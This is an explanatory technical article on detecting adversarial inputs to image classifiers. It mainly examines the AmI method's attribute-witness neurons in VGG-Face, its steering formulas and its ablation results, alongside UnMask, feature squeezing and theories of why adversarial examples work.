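# Detecting adversarial inputs by checking a classifier's decision against human-perceptible attributes

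## Adversarial inputs and the idea of an attribute check

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, usually while a person still recognises it correctly. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) changed the pixels of a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher so slightly that they had to magnify the difference fifty times to make it visible in print. VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network, classified the altered photograph as the actor A.J. Buckley. The eyes, nose and mouth look the same in both versions, and hardly anyone would mistake the altered photograph for one of Buckley.

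Several research groups have used this gap between the network and the human observer to build detectors that test whether the classifier's decision agrees with attributes. Attributes are properties of the thing shown that a person can perceive and name, such as the shape of a nose, a wheel, or the octagonal border of a road sign. This consistency check flags the input when the decision and the attributes disagree.

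### Classifiers, attacks and detectors

An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The first layer of the network turns this list into a second one, the activations of its neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, sums them, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Each later layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it, so the whole computation is F(x) = softmax(fⁿ(…f²(f¹(x)))), where x is the image and f¹ to fⁿ are the layers. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a neuron takes its inputs from only a small patch of the layer below. The softmax function converts the last layer's scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the class with the highest number is the decision. Training adjusts the weights until the decisions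 fit the labels, but it does not require any neuron to represent an attribute that people can perceive, such as a nose.

Training a network involves computing how fast the error changes with each weight. An attacker uses the same calculus to compute how fast the error changes with each pixel, then shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does it in many small ones. The attacker may want one particular wrong class, such as "Buckley" (a targeted attack), or any wrong class (an untargeted attack).

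Most attacks keep within a perturbation bound, a limit on how far the altered image x′ may lie from the original x, written ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The norm ‖·‖ defines this distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the L₂ norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the L₀ norm is the number of pixels changed. The bound is a stand-in for human judgement, since nobody has a formula for what a person would notice. Some attackers make visible changes instead, such as putting a conspicuous patch on the image or patterned glasses on the face.

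How much the adversary knows matters as much as how much the adversary may change. In the white-box setting, the adversary knows both the classifier and the detector. In the gray-box setting, the adversary knows only the classifier. Freitas, Chen and colleagues (2020) use these definitions in *UNMASK* and test their detector, UnMask, only in the gray-box setting. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, instead use "gray box" for an attacker who needs full access to the classifier only to train a generator of adversarial inputs.

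A detector's performance is measured by two numbers. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unaltered inputs that it wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, because a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate matters, because a detector with a 5% rate raises about 500 false alarms when it screens 10,000 ordinary photographs.

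### Why a decision and the visible attributes might part

Tao and colleagues argue that because the eyes, nose and mouth are almost identical in the two versions of the Fisher photograph, the network cannot have used them to arrive at "Buckley". They conclude that it must have relied on other neurons, which respond to abstract features that people can hardly perceive. The attribute check rests on the hypothesis that correct decisions depend on perceptible attributes, while adversarial ones depend on features that people cannot perceive.

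The argument skips a step. The nose in the photograph still looks the same to a person, but some of the altered pixels may well lie on it, and a neuron that normally responds to noses may respond differently to this one. Whether it does depends on the network and cannot be determined by looking at the picture.

A more developed case came a year later, and the designers of UnMask cite it as their ground. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial inputs to patterns in the data that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. A feature, in their framework, is any function f that assigns a number to an image; how furry the image looks would be one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and with features scaled to mean zero and variance one, they define:

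- A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the true label: the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least some ρ > 0.
- A useful feature is *robust* if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation δ: the average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) that an adversary can reach is still at least some γ > 0.

A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose that y·f(x) averages 0.3 for a faint texture and 0.8 for furriness, and that the permitted perturbation can lower either by 0.5. The texture falls to −0.2 and now points to the wrong class, while furriness falls to 0.3 and remains useful. Ordinary training favors features that predict the label, whether or not they are robust. It also gives no preference to features that people find natural, such as ears, over other signals that predict the label equally well.

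The evidence comes from experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, who perturbed every training image until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. With new labels drawn at random, it scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. They then made the task harder by choosing each new label according to the old one, so that the visible content of the training images consistently pointed to a wrong class. A classifier trained this way still scored 43.7%, which shows that it had learned from the perturbations.

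A companion experiment started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. The researchers rebuilt each training image to keep only what this network used. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images was fairly robust. When they used a standard network to rebuild the images, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

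These results support only half of the hypothesis behind the attribute check. They fit the claim that adversarial decisions rest on features people cannot perceive, but they count against the claim that correct decisions rest on perceptible ones, because the same imperceptible features help the classifier get ordinary images right. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such features, no explanation of its decisions can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A consistency check is compatible with these results if it assumes only that perceptible and imperceptible features point to the same class in an unaltered image and to different classes in an adversarial one. Freitas and colleagues designed UnMask around this weaker assumption, letting the classifier use any signal and restricting only the check to robust features. A detector that relies on correct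 decisions surviving when the imperceptible part of the computation is suppressed needs the stronger claim that those decisions rest on perceptible features.

The robust-feature account is widely accepted but not settled, and Ilyas and colleagues left room for other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) show that some adversarial inputs do not directly use predictive features. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and checked whether each adversarial input also affected them. If it did not, the attack had exploited a flaw specific to one set of weights, which they call an adversarial bug. Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the perturbation was small, but attacks on non-robust features predominated as it grew. This does little to weaken the attribute check, because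 visible attributes such as the wheel and the saddle are still in the image when an attack exploits a bug.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the dataset experiments with learning methods that use no labels, such as restoring masked parts of an image. In the worst of four learning methods on CIFAR-10, robust features preserved 79% of the accuracy obtainable from raw images and non-robust features preserved 31%, which fits the intuition that only perceptible features capture what an image shows. But the classifiers trained on "robust" images were hardly robust under the label-free methods, and even the one trained with labels had limited robustness against a stronger set of attacks. A network may therefore not read a feature reliably under attack, even if a person can see it.

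*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive pieces of perceptible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, perceptible and imperceptible features are entangled, and an attack may work through part of the same attribute that the detector checks.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if it lets their directions in activation space overlap slightly. Activating one feature then produces a weak false signal in the features it overlaps with. These signals are normally small, but an adversary can activate many overlapping features slightly so that the signals add up to a large error in a target feature. In small artificial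 networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap made the networks more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training on overlap, which they measured indirectly.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. In networks of the same artificial kind, adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 features out of 100 that he had designated non-robust by making their signal thirty times weaker than that of the others. Because he built in this difference, the result is weak evidence about photographs.

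If interference or entanglement explains much of why adversarial inputs work, an attack can disturb the neurons that respond to a nose along with all the others. A detector's reliability then depends heavily on where it gets its evidence about attributes and how it interprets agreement between those attributes and the classifier's decision.

### Three meanings of agreement

Existing detectors work with three different notions of agreement between a decision and the attributes.

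- *Survival under emphasis.* The decision agrees with the attributes if it stays the same when the neurons that respond to attributes are strengthened and the others weakened, as in the face-recognition detector of Tao and colleagues.
- *Match with expectation.* The decision agrees if the attributes found in the image are those expected of the class. In UnMask's standard example the classifier returns "bird", the image contains a wheel, a frame and pedals, and none of these belongs to a bird.
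- *Satisfaction of rules.* The decision agrees if it and the attributes together satisfy written rules, for instance that a stop sign has an octagonal border.

The three checks measure different things. Checking whether a decision survives when attributes are emphasized requires no list of what each class looks like, but its evidence comes from inside the attacked network, where interference would do its damage. Checking whether the attributes match those expected of the class requires such a list, and it fails where classes share their parts. Fisher and Buckley both have two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so checking for these would find nothing wrong. UnMask obtains its attributes from a separate model, and Freitas and colleagues argue that an adversary would have to change the class and all the parts at once to get past it. But that model is also a neural network, and an adversary who knows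 of it can attack it. Written rules can express more than a list, including that an attribute excludes a class, but somebody has to write them, and the system still has to detect attributes such as the octagon.

A detector can also look for inconsistency without using attributes. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observe that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that an adversary can exploit the surplus. Their detector simplifies the image, runs the same classifier on the original and simplified versions, and compares the two lists of class probabilities. One simplification reduces the number of colour levels. If every pixel of a handwritten digit is rounded to black or white at half brightness, a change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 has no effect on a pixel that began below 0.2 or above 0.8. Another simplification replaces each pixel with the median of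 its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for complete disagreement. The detector applies several simplifications, keeps the highest score and flags the input if that score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that no more than 5% of unaltered training images would exceed it.

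Xu and colleagues report average detection rates of 98% on handwritten digits and about 85% on two sets of photographs, against eleven attacks by adversaries unaware of the detector. The rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best combination of simplifications detected every successful input from one strong attack under the L₂ norm, but only 21% of those from the much cruder fast gradient sign method.

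Feature squeezing resembles survival under emphasis in that both compare a classifier's decision with a second decision made under altered conditions. Squeezing removes fine detail from the pixels regardless of what it depicts, so it can also remove subtle cues to a person's identity. The face-recognition detector instead changes activations inside the network, which requires first identifying the neurons that respond to attributes such as the nose.

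## Finding the neurons that respond to a face attribute

Tao and colleagues built their detector, AmI (short for "Attacks meet Interpretability"), for VGG-Face. The method first searches for attribute witnesses. A nose witness, for example, is a neuron whose activation changes when the nose in the picture changes and stays the same when the nose does. The method then strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other neurons, so any error in the search carries over into the detector.

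VGG-Face passes a photograph through thirteen convolutional layers, interspersed with five pooling layers that shrink the picture, and then through fully connected layers, where each neuron takes input from the whole layer below. Each filter in a convolutional layer slides across the entire image, and its responses form a map called a channel. Tao and colleagues count each channel as one neuron, so a neuron in the third pooling layer is a 28 × 28 grid of activations. By this count, the twenty layers they searched contain about 13,900 neurons, ranging from 64 in the first layer to 4,096 in each of the last two.

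Finding the neurons that respond to an attribute such as the nose requires knowing where that attribute is in each photograph. An open-source toolkit called dlib outlines the regions of the face, and people then label each outline as left eye, right eye, nose or mouth. Tao and colleagues chose manual labelling over an attribute-recognition network because they feared that the network's mistakes would obscure whether their idea worked. They used only ten photographs from the VGG Face dataset, kept them out of the later tests, and point out that the same labelled photographs can be used for other networks. They call ten "empirically sufficient". A NeurIPS reviewer asked why they had not used more, and the published version contains no comparison with a larger set.

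### Swapping the nose and keeping the nose

The first of two tests is attribute substitution. It starts from one face, the base image x. A program replaces the nose with another person's and leaves the rest of the face alone, which gives a second image, x_sub. Both images go through the network, and the program records how much the activation aⱼ of each neuron j differs between them. A neuron becomes a candidate if its change is larger than the median change in its layer:

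S = { j : |aⱼ(x) − aⱼ(x_sub)| > median change in the layer }

The candidates include neurons that respond to noses, but also neurons that respond to almost any change to the face. According to Tao and colleagues, earlier methods for linking neurons to objects stop at this step, so they collect many neurons that are related to an attribute but not essential to it.

Ideally, a witness would change if and only if the nose changes. Substitution tests whether the neuron changes when the nose changes. The converse is that if the neuron changes, the nose must have changed. Nobody can test this directly, because the network computes activations from an image and cannot be run backwards to show what a change in one neuron does to the nose. But the converse is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "if the nose does not change, the neuron does not change", which can be tested by running the network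 forwards.

This second test is attribute preservation. The program pastes the nose from the base image onto other people's faces, so that everything except the nose differs from the base image. Calling such an image x_keep, it retains the neurons whose change is at or below the median:

P = { j : |aⱼ(x) − aⱼ(x_keep)| ≤ median change in the layer }

The nose witnesses in a layer are the neurons in both sets, S ∩ P, and the full list is the union of these intersections over all layers. Tao and colleagues compute the substitution set for each of the ten photographs and take a majority vote, so that one unusual face cannot determine the result.

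They swap noses instead of covering them with a black or white rectangle, which they report works poorly, though they give no figures. Covering the nose reveals which neurons respond to whether a nose is present. Every face has a nose, so its presence doesn't help tell Fisher from Buckley, but its shape and colour might.

An invented layer of six neurons shows how the two tests work together. The numbers are the changes in activation for one base image.

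| Neuron | What it responds to | Change when the nose is swapped | Change when only the nose is kept | In S | In P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shape of the nose | 0.9 | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| B | Seam around a pasted patch | 0.8 | 0.7 | yes | no |
| C | Width of the nostrils | 0.6 | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| D | Hairline | 0.2 | 0.9 | no | no |
| E | Jaw | 0.1 | 0.6 | no | no |
| F | Nothing in these photographs | 0.0 | 0.0 | no | yes |

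The median is 0.4 in both columns. Substitution selects A, B and C, and preservation selects A, C and F, so only A and C pass both tests. Each test excludes a kind of neuron that the other selects. Neuron B reacts to the pasting itself, which happens in both tests, so preservation excludes it. Neuron F never reacts to anything, so it passes preservation but fails substitution. If C exceeded the substitution median in only four of the ten photographs, the vote would remove it too.

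The example also shows a weakness: the logical argument is about whether neurons change, but the medians only rank neurons against others in the same layer. About half of a layer counts as "changed" and about half as "unchanged", regardless of how large the changes are. If every number in the first column were a hundred times smaller, so that swapping noses barely affected the layer, the program would still select A, B and C. The neurons that pass both tests are the closest in their layer to the ideal relation, but they may still be far from it.

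### Why so few neurons survive

If each median splits a layer in half and the two splits are independent of each other, a quarter of the neurons should end up in both sets. That would be about 128 in a layer of 512. Tao and colleagues report fewer than 20 in every layer, as these examples show:

| Layer | Neurons | A quarter of the layer | Left eye | Right eye | Nose | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
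| conv2_2 | 128 | 32 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| conv3_3 | 256 | 64 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| conv4_1 | 512 | 128 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 19 |
| conv4_3 | 512 | 128 | 15 | 10 | 17 | 12 |
| conv5_3 | 512 | 128 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Across all twenty layers, there are 58 witnesses for the right eye, 72 each for the left eye and the nose, and 104 for the mouth. Tao and colleagues comment on the pattern only to say that layers without witnesses fuse features instead of abstracting them. They do not explain why the other layers have so few.

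One likely reason is that the splits are not independent. Some neurons react strongly to almost any change in a face, so they pass the substitution test but fail the preservation test. Others hardly react at all, so they pass preservation but fail substitution. This leaves few neurons that pass both, and if the two tests ranked the neurons in exactly the same order, no neuron would pass both. The effect should be strongest in the last layers, where each neuron draws on the whole face, and fc7 yields at most one witness per attribute out of 4,096 neurons. If this explanation is right, the filter works as intended, and the low counts mean that few neurons are specific to an attribute.

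The majority vote could also account for much of the shortfall, depending on how the program applies it. If neurons behave at random, each passes each test in half of the photographs. When the program votes on S and P separately and then intersects the results, a neuron needs at least six votes out of ten in each. A random neuron has about a 38% chance of passing one vote and a 14% chance of passing both, which leaves 73 neurons in a layer of 512. When the program instead intersects the two sets for each photograph and then votes, a random neuron has only a 2% chance of being selected, which leaves about 10. The published formulas don't show which order the program uses. In the three convolutional layers of the fourth block, the reported counts average 10.6 per attribute, close to what the second procedure would select from random neurons, so the size of a witness set is not evidence that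 its neurons respond to the attribute.

Other numbers in the same results show that the search picks up something systematic in the network, not pure noise. If the selection were random, the second procedure would leave about 80 neurons in fc7, far more than the one or none reported. The overlaps between attributes are also larger than chance would produce. In conv4_1, the left eye has nine witnesses and the right eye has seven, and five neurons belong to both sets. Two random sets of those sizes would share a neuron only about once in every eight tries.

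It is less clear whether the method picks up individual attributes. The two eyes could well share neurons, since eyes look alike and a channel applies the same filter everywhere in the image. But in conv4_1 the nose and the mouth also share five neurons. A strict two-way relation would make this impossible, because a shared neuron would have to both change and stay the same when the mouth changes and the nose does not. The medians permit such overlaps because they require only a comparatively large or small change. In the first layer, a single neuron is the witness for all four attributes, although its filter covers only a few pixels at a time and cannot distinguish a nose from a mouth. Tao and colleagues acknowledge the overlaps and suggest that the shared neurons represent correlations between attributes.

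Another possibility is that VGG-Face has no neurons dedicated to noses. If networks store features as overlapping directions, as Gorton and Lewis propose, information about the nose may be spread across many neurons that also serve other purposes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that concepts need not line up with individual neurons, but they found that neurons could describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break activations down into more interpretable units. This makes searching single neurons more reasonable in principle, but does not show that a face network has a neuron for each attribute.

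Counting how often each witness passes both tests across the ten photographs would help to choose between these explanations. Neurons specific to the nose should pass in nearly all of them, while neurons that were selected by chance should mostly pass in just over half. The same reviewer asked how consistent the witnesses were across inputs, but the published paper gives no figure. Two later reproductions, *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) and *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), reran the detector but did not report new witness counts.

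Indirect evidence supports using the intersection. When Tao and colleagues selected witnesses by substitution alone or preservation alone, the finished detector wrongly flagged two to three times as many unaltered photographs as it did with both tests. They attribute this to the larger number of neurons that pass a single test.

### Reading attributes from the witnesses

Tao and colleagues checked the quality of the witnesses by testing whether their activations could be used to tell if an attribute is present. For each attribute, they trained a small two-layer network to predict its presence from the activations of its witnesses in all layers. They trained the network on 2,000 images from the VGG Face dataset, half with the attribute and half without, and tested it on 400 other images, split the same way, from VGG Face and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a dataset showing different people.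 For comparison, they did the same with the activations of fc7, a layer that the creators of VGG-Face regarded as an abstract description of the face.

| Attribute | VGG Face: fc7 | VGG Face: witnesses | LFW: fc7 | LFW: witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 83.0% | 94.0% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| Right eye | 83.0% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Nose | 95.5% | 98.5% | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| Mouth | 85.5% | 99.0% | 93.5% | 96.5% |

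The witnesses were more accurate than fc7 in all eight comparisons, although there are at most 104 of them per attribute and fc7 has 4,096 neurons. Guessing would give 50%. On unfamiliar people, the witnesses' lead shrank for the mouth and both eyes, to one point for the right eye, but grew from 3 points to 6 for the nose. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests that each dataset had 200 test images and that the one-point lead for the right eye is a difference of two images.

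Comparing the witnesses with fc7 makes the result hard to interpret. VGG-Face was trained to tell people apart, and since all faces have noses, its last layers have little need to encode whether one is present. The witnesses come mostly from the middle layers, which retain more of the image's content. Any hundred neurons from those layers might work just as well. The fair comparison would be with randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, or with the neurons that only one of the two tests selects. Another reviewer asked for the latter, but the published results include neither.

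The test also doesn't match the purpose of the search, which was to find neurons that respond to differences between one person's nose and another's. Tao and colleagues swapped noses for that purpose and rejected blanking because it reveals only whether a nose is present, but their quality test measures only that too. A neuron could pass it perfectly while responding identically to Fisher's nose and Buckley's. To match the search, the small network would have to tell kinds of noses apart, such as broad from narrow.

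Even a perfect result on such a test would not show that VGG-Face uses the information. The raw pixels already contain all the information about the nose, so a good classifier could read the attribute from them before VGG-Face had computed anything. Similarly, if a neuron were active whenever a nose was present but all its outgoing connections had a weight of zero, the small network would read the attribute from it without error, even though the neuron had no effect on which person VGG-Face identifies.

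Diniz and Schwartz, in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, also predicted face attributes from the hidden layers of recognition networks. They interpret the accuracy as an indicator of how well the network has implicitly learned an attribute, which is a weaker claim than saying the network uses the attribute to make its decisions. In a recorded talk, the interpretability researcher David Bau (2026) makes the same distinction between the information present in a network and the information it uses to determine its output. He recommends tracing cause and effect through the computation to find the information the network uses. Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers made a related complaint when they asked Tao and colleagues to stop describing the link between attributes and neurons as causal, and the published version describes it as a correspondence.

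To show that a decision depends on particular neurons, one must change those neurons and see whether the decision changes. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar (2026) used this kind of test to compare methods for selecting important neurons in five language models, setting the weights of individual neurons to zero. Methods that estimate each neuron's contribution to the output were much better at identifying dispensable neurons than methods that use the size of activations or weights. In a second experiment, zeroing selected neurons made a model refuse requests involving hate and crime, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers did not. AmI also selects neurons by their activations alone, though it uses how much they change rather than how large they are. Tao and colleagues do not report the equivalent experiment on VGG-Face, which would silence the nose witnesses in one run and equally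 many random neurons from the same layers in another, then compare how often the network still recognises the person.

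## Comparing the network with an attribute-steered copy

AmI runs every photograph through VGG-Face twice, the first time normally. In the second run, it adjusts each layer's activations before they reach the next layer, raising those of the witnesses and lowering those of many other neurons. Tao and colleagues call the network in this run the attribute-steered model. It keeps the original weights and needs no further training. If the two runs produce different identities, AmI flags the photograph.

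Tao and colleagues believe the network recognises people by their eyes, nose and mouth. If so, the attribute-steered copy should agree with the original network on who is in an unaltered photograph, but disagree when the photograph is adversarial.

### How far the copy departs from the original

Weakening applies only to non-witnesses whose activation v is higher than μ, the mean activation of the witnesses in the same layer. The program replaces v with

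v′ = e^(−(v − μ)/(α·σ)) · v

where σ is the standard deviation of the witness activations and α, which Tao and colleagues set to 100, controls how gentle the reduction is. The further an activation lies above μ, the larger the share it loses.

Strengthening applies to every witness:

v′ = ε·v + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(β·σ))) · v

With ε at 1.15, every witness gains at least 15%. The second term adds between 0% and almost 100% more, depending on how far v lies above "min". Tao and colleagues do not define "min", but it is presumably the lowest witness activation in the layer. The parameter β, set to 60, controls how quickly the extra gain grows. They chose ε and β using 100 unaltered photographs that they kept out of the tests. Ma and colleagues quote the corresponding line of code, which applies the same formula by multiplying an activation by 2.15 − e^(−x/60), where x is the distance above the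 minimum in standard deviations.

Suppose an activation lies three standard deviations above its reference value (μ for weakening, the minimum for strengthening). Weakening multiplies a non-witness by e^(−0.03), or about 0.97. Strengthening multiplies a witness by 1.15 + (1 − e^(−0.05)), or about 1.20, and most of this increase comes from the fixed 1.15. The table gives the multipliers for other distances. It includes β = 8 because Ma and Ye had to lower β to that value to match the published detection rates for patch attacks.

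| Standard deviations above the reference value | Weakening, α = 100 | Strengthening, β = 60 | Strengthening, β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.17 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 1.72 | 2.15 |

For activations of ordinary size, then, the default copy differs only slightly from the original. A non-witness would have to lie 69 standard deviations above the witness mean to lose half its activation. Such values may still occur, because if most witness activations in a layer are close to zero, σ is small, and an ordinary activation elsewhere in the layer can lie many standard deviations above the mean. Tao and colleagues do not report the distribution of activations. They also don't explain how the program weakens neurons in layers without witnesses, such as the first pooling layer, where μ and σ do not exist. Small changes can also accumulate,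 since every layer computes from activations that the program has already adjusted in the layers below.

The copy also alters the pooling layers, more crudely. In the third pooling layer, pool3, the program cuts a two-cell margin off every non-witness's 28 × 28 grid and stretches the remaining 24 × 24 cells back to full size by interpolation. This discards 27% of the grid and magnifies the rest by a sixth. The witness grids keep their original size. Tao and colleagues call this an "attribute conserving transformation" and use it to further corrupt the features an attack relies on.

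By the paper's own counts, pool3 has at most 15 witnesses among its 256 neurons, so the program magnifies at least 241 of them. The effect resembles zooming in on the face halfway through the network, and it would be nearly the same if the witnesses had been chosen at random. Near the edges, the zoom moves the contents of a grid by up to two cells, or 16 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide, which seems a much larger change than a 3% reduction in a few activations.

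### The 2018 results

Tao and colleagues tested the detector in 2018 against seven attacks, with 100 adversarial inputs for each. Two attacks make visible changes, one with a patch and the other with patterned glasses. Three are versions of an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (C&W), which searches for the smallest perturbation, measured by the L₀, L₂ or L∞ norm, that leads to a chosen class. The other two, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM), are untargeted. BIM repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size. Tao and colleagues ran each targeted attack with two target classes, the first in the network's list and the one after the correct class, for twelve results in all. None of the attacks used information about the detector, so this was a gray-box test.

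AmI detected 94% of the adversarial inputs on average, with a false positive rate of 9.91% on photographs from the VGG Face dataset. On the same images, feature squeezing detected 55%, with a false positive rate of 23.32%. On 1,000 random images from CelebA, another collection of celebrity photographs, AmI wrongly flagged 8.97% and feature squeezing 28.43%. Tao and colleagues suspect that squeezing removes simple features, such as fine gradations of colour, that the network also needs to recognise ordinary faces.

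The high false positive rate of feature squeezing suggests that its threshold fit poorly, since Xu and colleagues had set theirs for a rate below 5%. But a better threshold would not have made it match AmI. Raising the threshold reduces both false positives and detections, so at AmI's false positive rate the same squeezers would have detected at most 55% of adversarial inputs. Other squeezers might have done better. Xu and colleagues chose a different combination for each dataset, and Tao and colleagues do not state which one they used for faces.

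AmI's own false positive rate, about one photograph in ten, is high for practical use, and it is also a rough estimate. All ten false positive rates that Tao and colleagues report for the VGG Face dataset match whole numbers of photographs out of 343, and AmI's 9.91% is 34 out of 343. If the test set was that small, chance alone could shift the rate by about three percentage points in either direction.

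### Taking the detector apart

Tao and colleagues also ran the detector with parts removed. The table gives the range of detection rates for attacks with several settings. The last column is the average of all twelve results.

| Version | False positives | Patch | Glasses | C&W | FGSM | BIM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 9.91% | 97–98% | 85% | 91–100% | 91% | 90% | 94% |
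| Weakening only | 7.87% | 94–97% | 71–76% | 83–99% | 86% | 87% | 89% |
| Strengthening only | 2.33% | 8–19% | 16–19% | 76–100% | 46% | 41% | 58% |
| Witnesses from substitution only | 20.41% | 96–98% | 97% | 93–100% | 85% | 76% | 95% |
| Witnesses from preservation only | 30.61% | 89–96% | 69–75% | 94–99% | 87% | 89% | 90% |
| Without left-eye witnesses | 18.37% | 97–99% | 75–79% | 88–99% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
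| Without right-eye witnesses | 18.08% | 93–96% | 73–80% | 86–99% | 86% | 87% | 90% |
| Without nose witnesses | 27.41% | 97–99% | 78–84% | 91–99% | 94% | 90% | 93% |
| Without mouth witnesses | 20.99% | 91–97% | 74–79% | 86–100% | 86% | 87% | 91% |

Weakening alone comes within five percentage points of the full method's detection rate and wrongly flags seven fewer photographs out of 343. Strengthening alone misses most patch and glasses attacks, although it catches most C&W inputs and raises very few false alarms. When Tao and colleagues added strengthening to weakening, it helped most against glasses attacks and the L₀ version of C&W.

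A NeurIPS reviewer asked Tao and colleagues why strengthening fails on patches and glasses, and why it differs from weakening at all. The reviewer reasoned that if only the ratio between witnesses and other neurons matters, raising one group should have much the same effect as lowering the other. The published version does not answer these questions.

The formulas suggest one, because weakening changes more than that ratio. The four attributes together have at most 306 witnesses, about 2% of the network's neurons. Strengthening therefore affects few neurons, and at the default settings it multiplies most of them by similar factors. Weakening can affect the other 98%, and it changes the balance among them because it reduces large activations more than moderate ones and leaves those below μ unchanged.

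The results for weakening also include the effect of cropping and resizing, which could account for much of the detection because the published experiments never test that step separately. Cropping would reduce the effect of a patch near the edge of a photograph, but not of glasses, which sit in the middle of the face. This explanation is a guess without a separate test, but it would fit the results for weakening alone, which detected nearly all the patches and only about three quarters of the glasses.

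Glasses also fit the theory poorly, because they visibly change the area around the eyes instead of leaving the perceptible attributes unchanged. A person still recognises the wearer, but the eyes look different, and the witness neurons for the eyes may well respond to the frames. The full method had its lowest detection rate, 85%, on this attack.

### Do the attributes do the detecting?

The choice of neurons to strengthen has little effect on detection. Detection averaged 95% with witnesses from the substitution test alone and 90% with witnesses from the preservation test alone. The two tests select neurons for opposite behaviour. If the two sets overlap as little as the short witness lists suggest, the detector works about equally well with two largely different groups of neurons.

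The false positive rate depends much more on the choice, and was far higher with either single test than with the intersection. Tao and colleagues believe this is because strengthening too many neurons spoils the classification of unaltered photographs. If they are right, the size of the set is the important factor, and a small set of arbitrary neurons might be just as harmless.

Leaving out the nose had a similar effect. The false positive rate nearly tripled, from 9.91% to 27.41% (34 photographs to 94), while average detection fell by one percentage point and detection of FGSM rose by three. Tao and colleagues conclude from the stable detection rates that AmI is robust to changes in the set of witnesses, but they do not discuss the increase in false positives.

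The extra false alarms are the best evidence in these experiments that the nose witnesses matter for recognition. When they are excluded, at most 72 neurons move from the strengthened group to the weakened one, and the second run assigns a different identity to 60 more people. The number of neurons does not explain the size of the effect, because excluding the 104 mouth witnesses did less damage. But part of the damage may occur because the program computes μ and σ from the witnesses, so excluding some of them changes how strongly it weakens every other neuron in the layer.

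None of this shows that the nose helps to detect attacks. If the nose helped, more attacks should have got past the detector without it. Tao and colleagues could reply that the eyes and mouth provide enough evidence by themselves, and their results cannot rule this out because they always kept three attributes. But the results fit equally well with another explanation, that almost any disturbance of the network changes its decision on an adversarial input, and the witnesses mainly help to keep its decisions on unaltered photographs the same.

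The obvious way to decide between these accounts is to pick random neurons, as many in each layer as there are witnesses, strengthen them and weaken the rest, adjust the settings until the false positive rate is again about 10%, and compare the detection rates. Tao and colleagues do not report such a control. A reviewer had asked them to try other sets of attributes, such as the upper, middle and lower regions of the face. This would have come close to a control, but the published version includes only one of the reviewer's suggestions, the removal of single attributes.

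Other researchers have detected adversarial inputs by making random changes unrelated to attributes. *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018), published some months before the AmI paper, reported that adversarial and normal inputs differ markedly in their sensitivity to random perturbations. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, then made the random changes inside the network. In one version of their method, they reversed the sign of the weights of a few randomly chosen neurons. They discarded any altered network that had lost more than a tenth of its accuracy, and counted how often the others classified an image differently from the original network.

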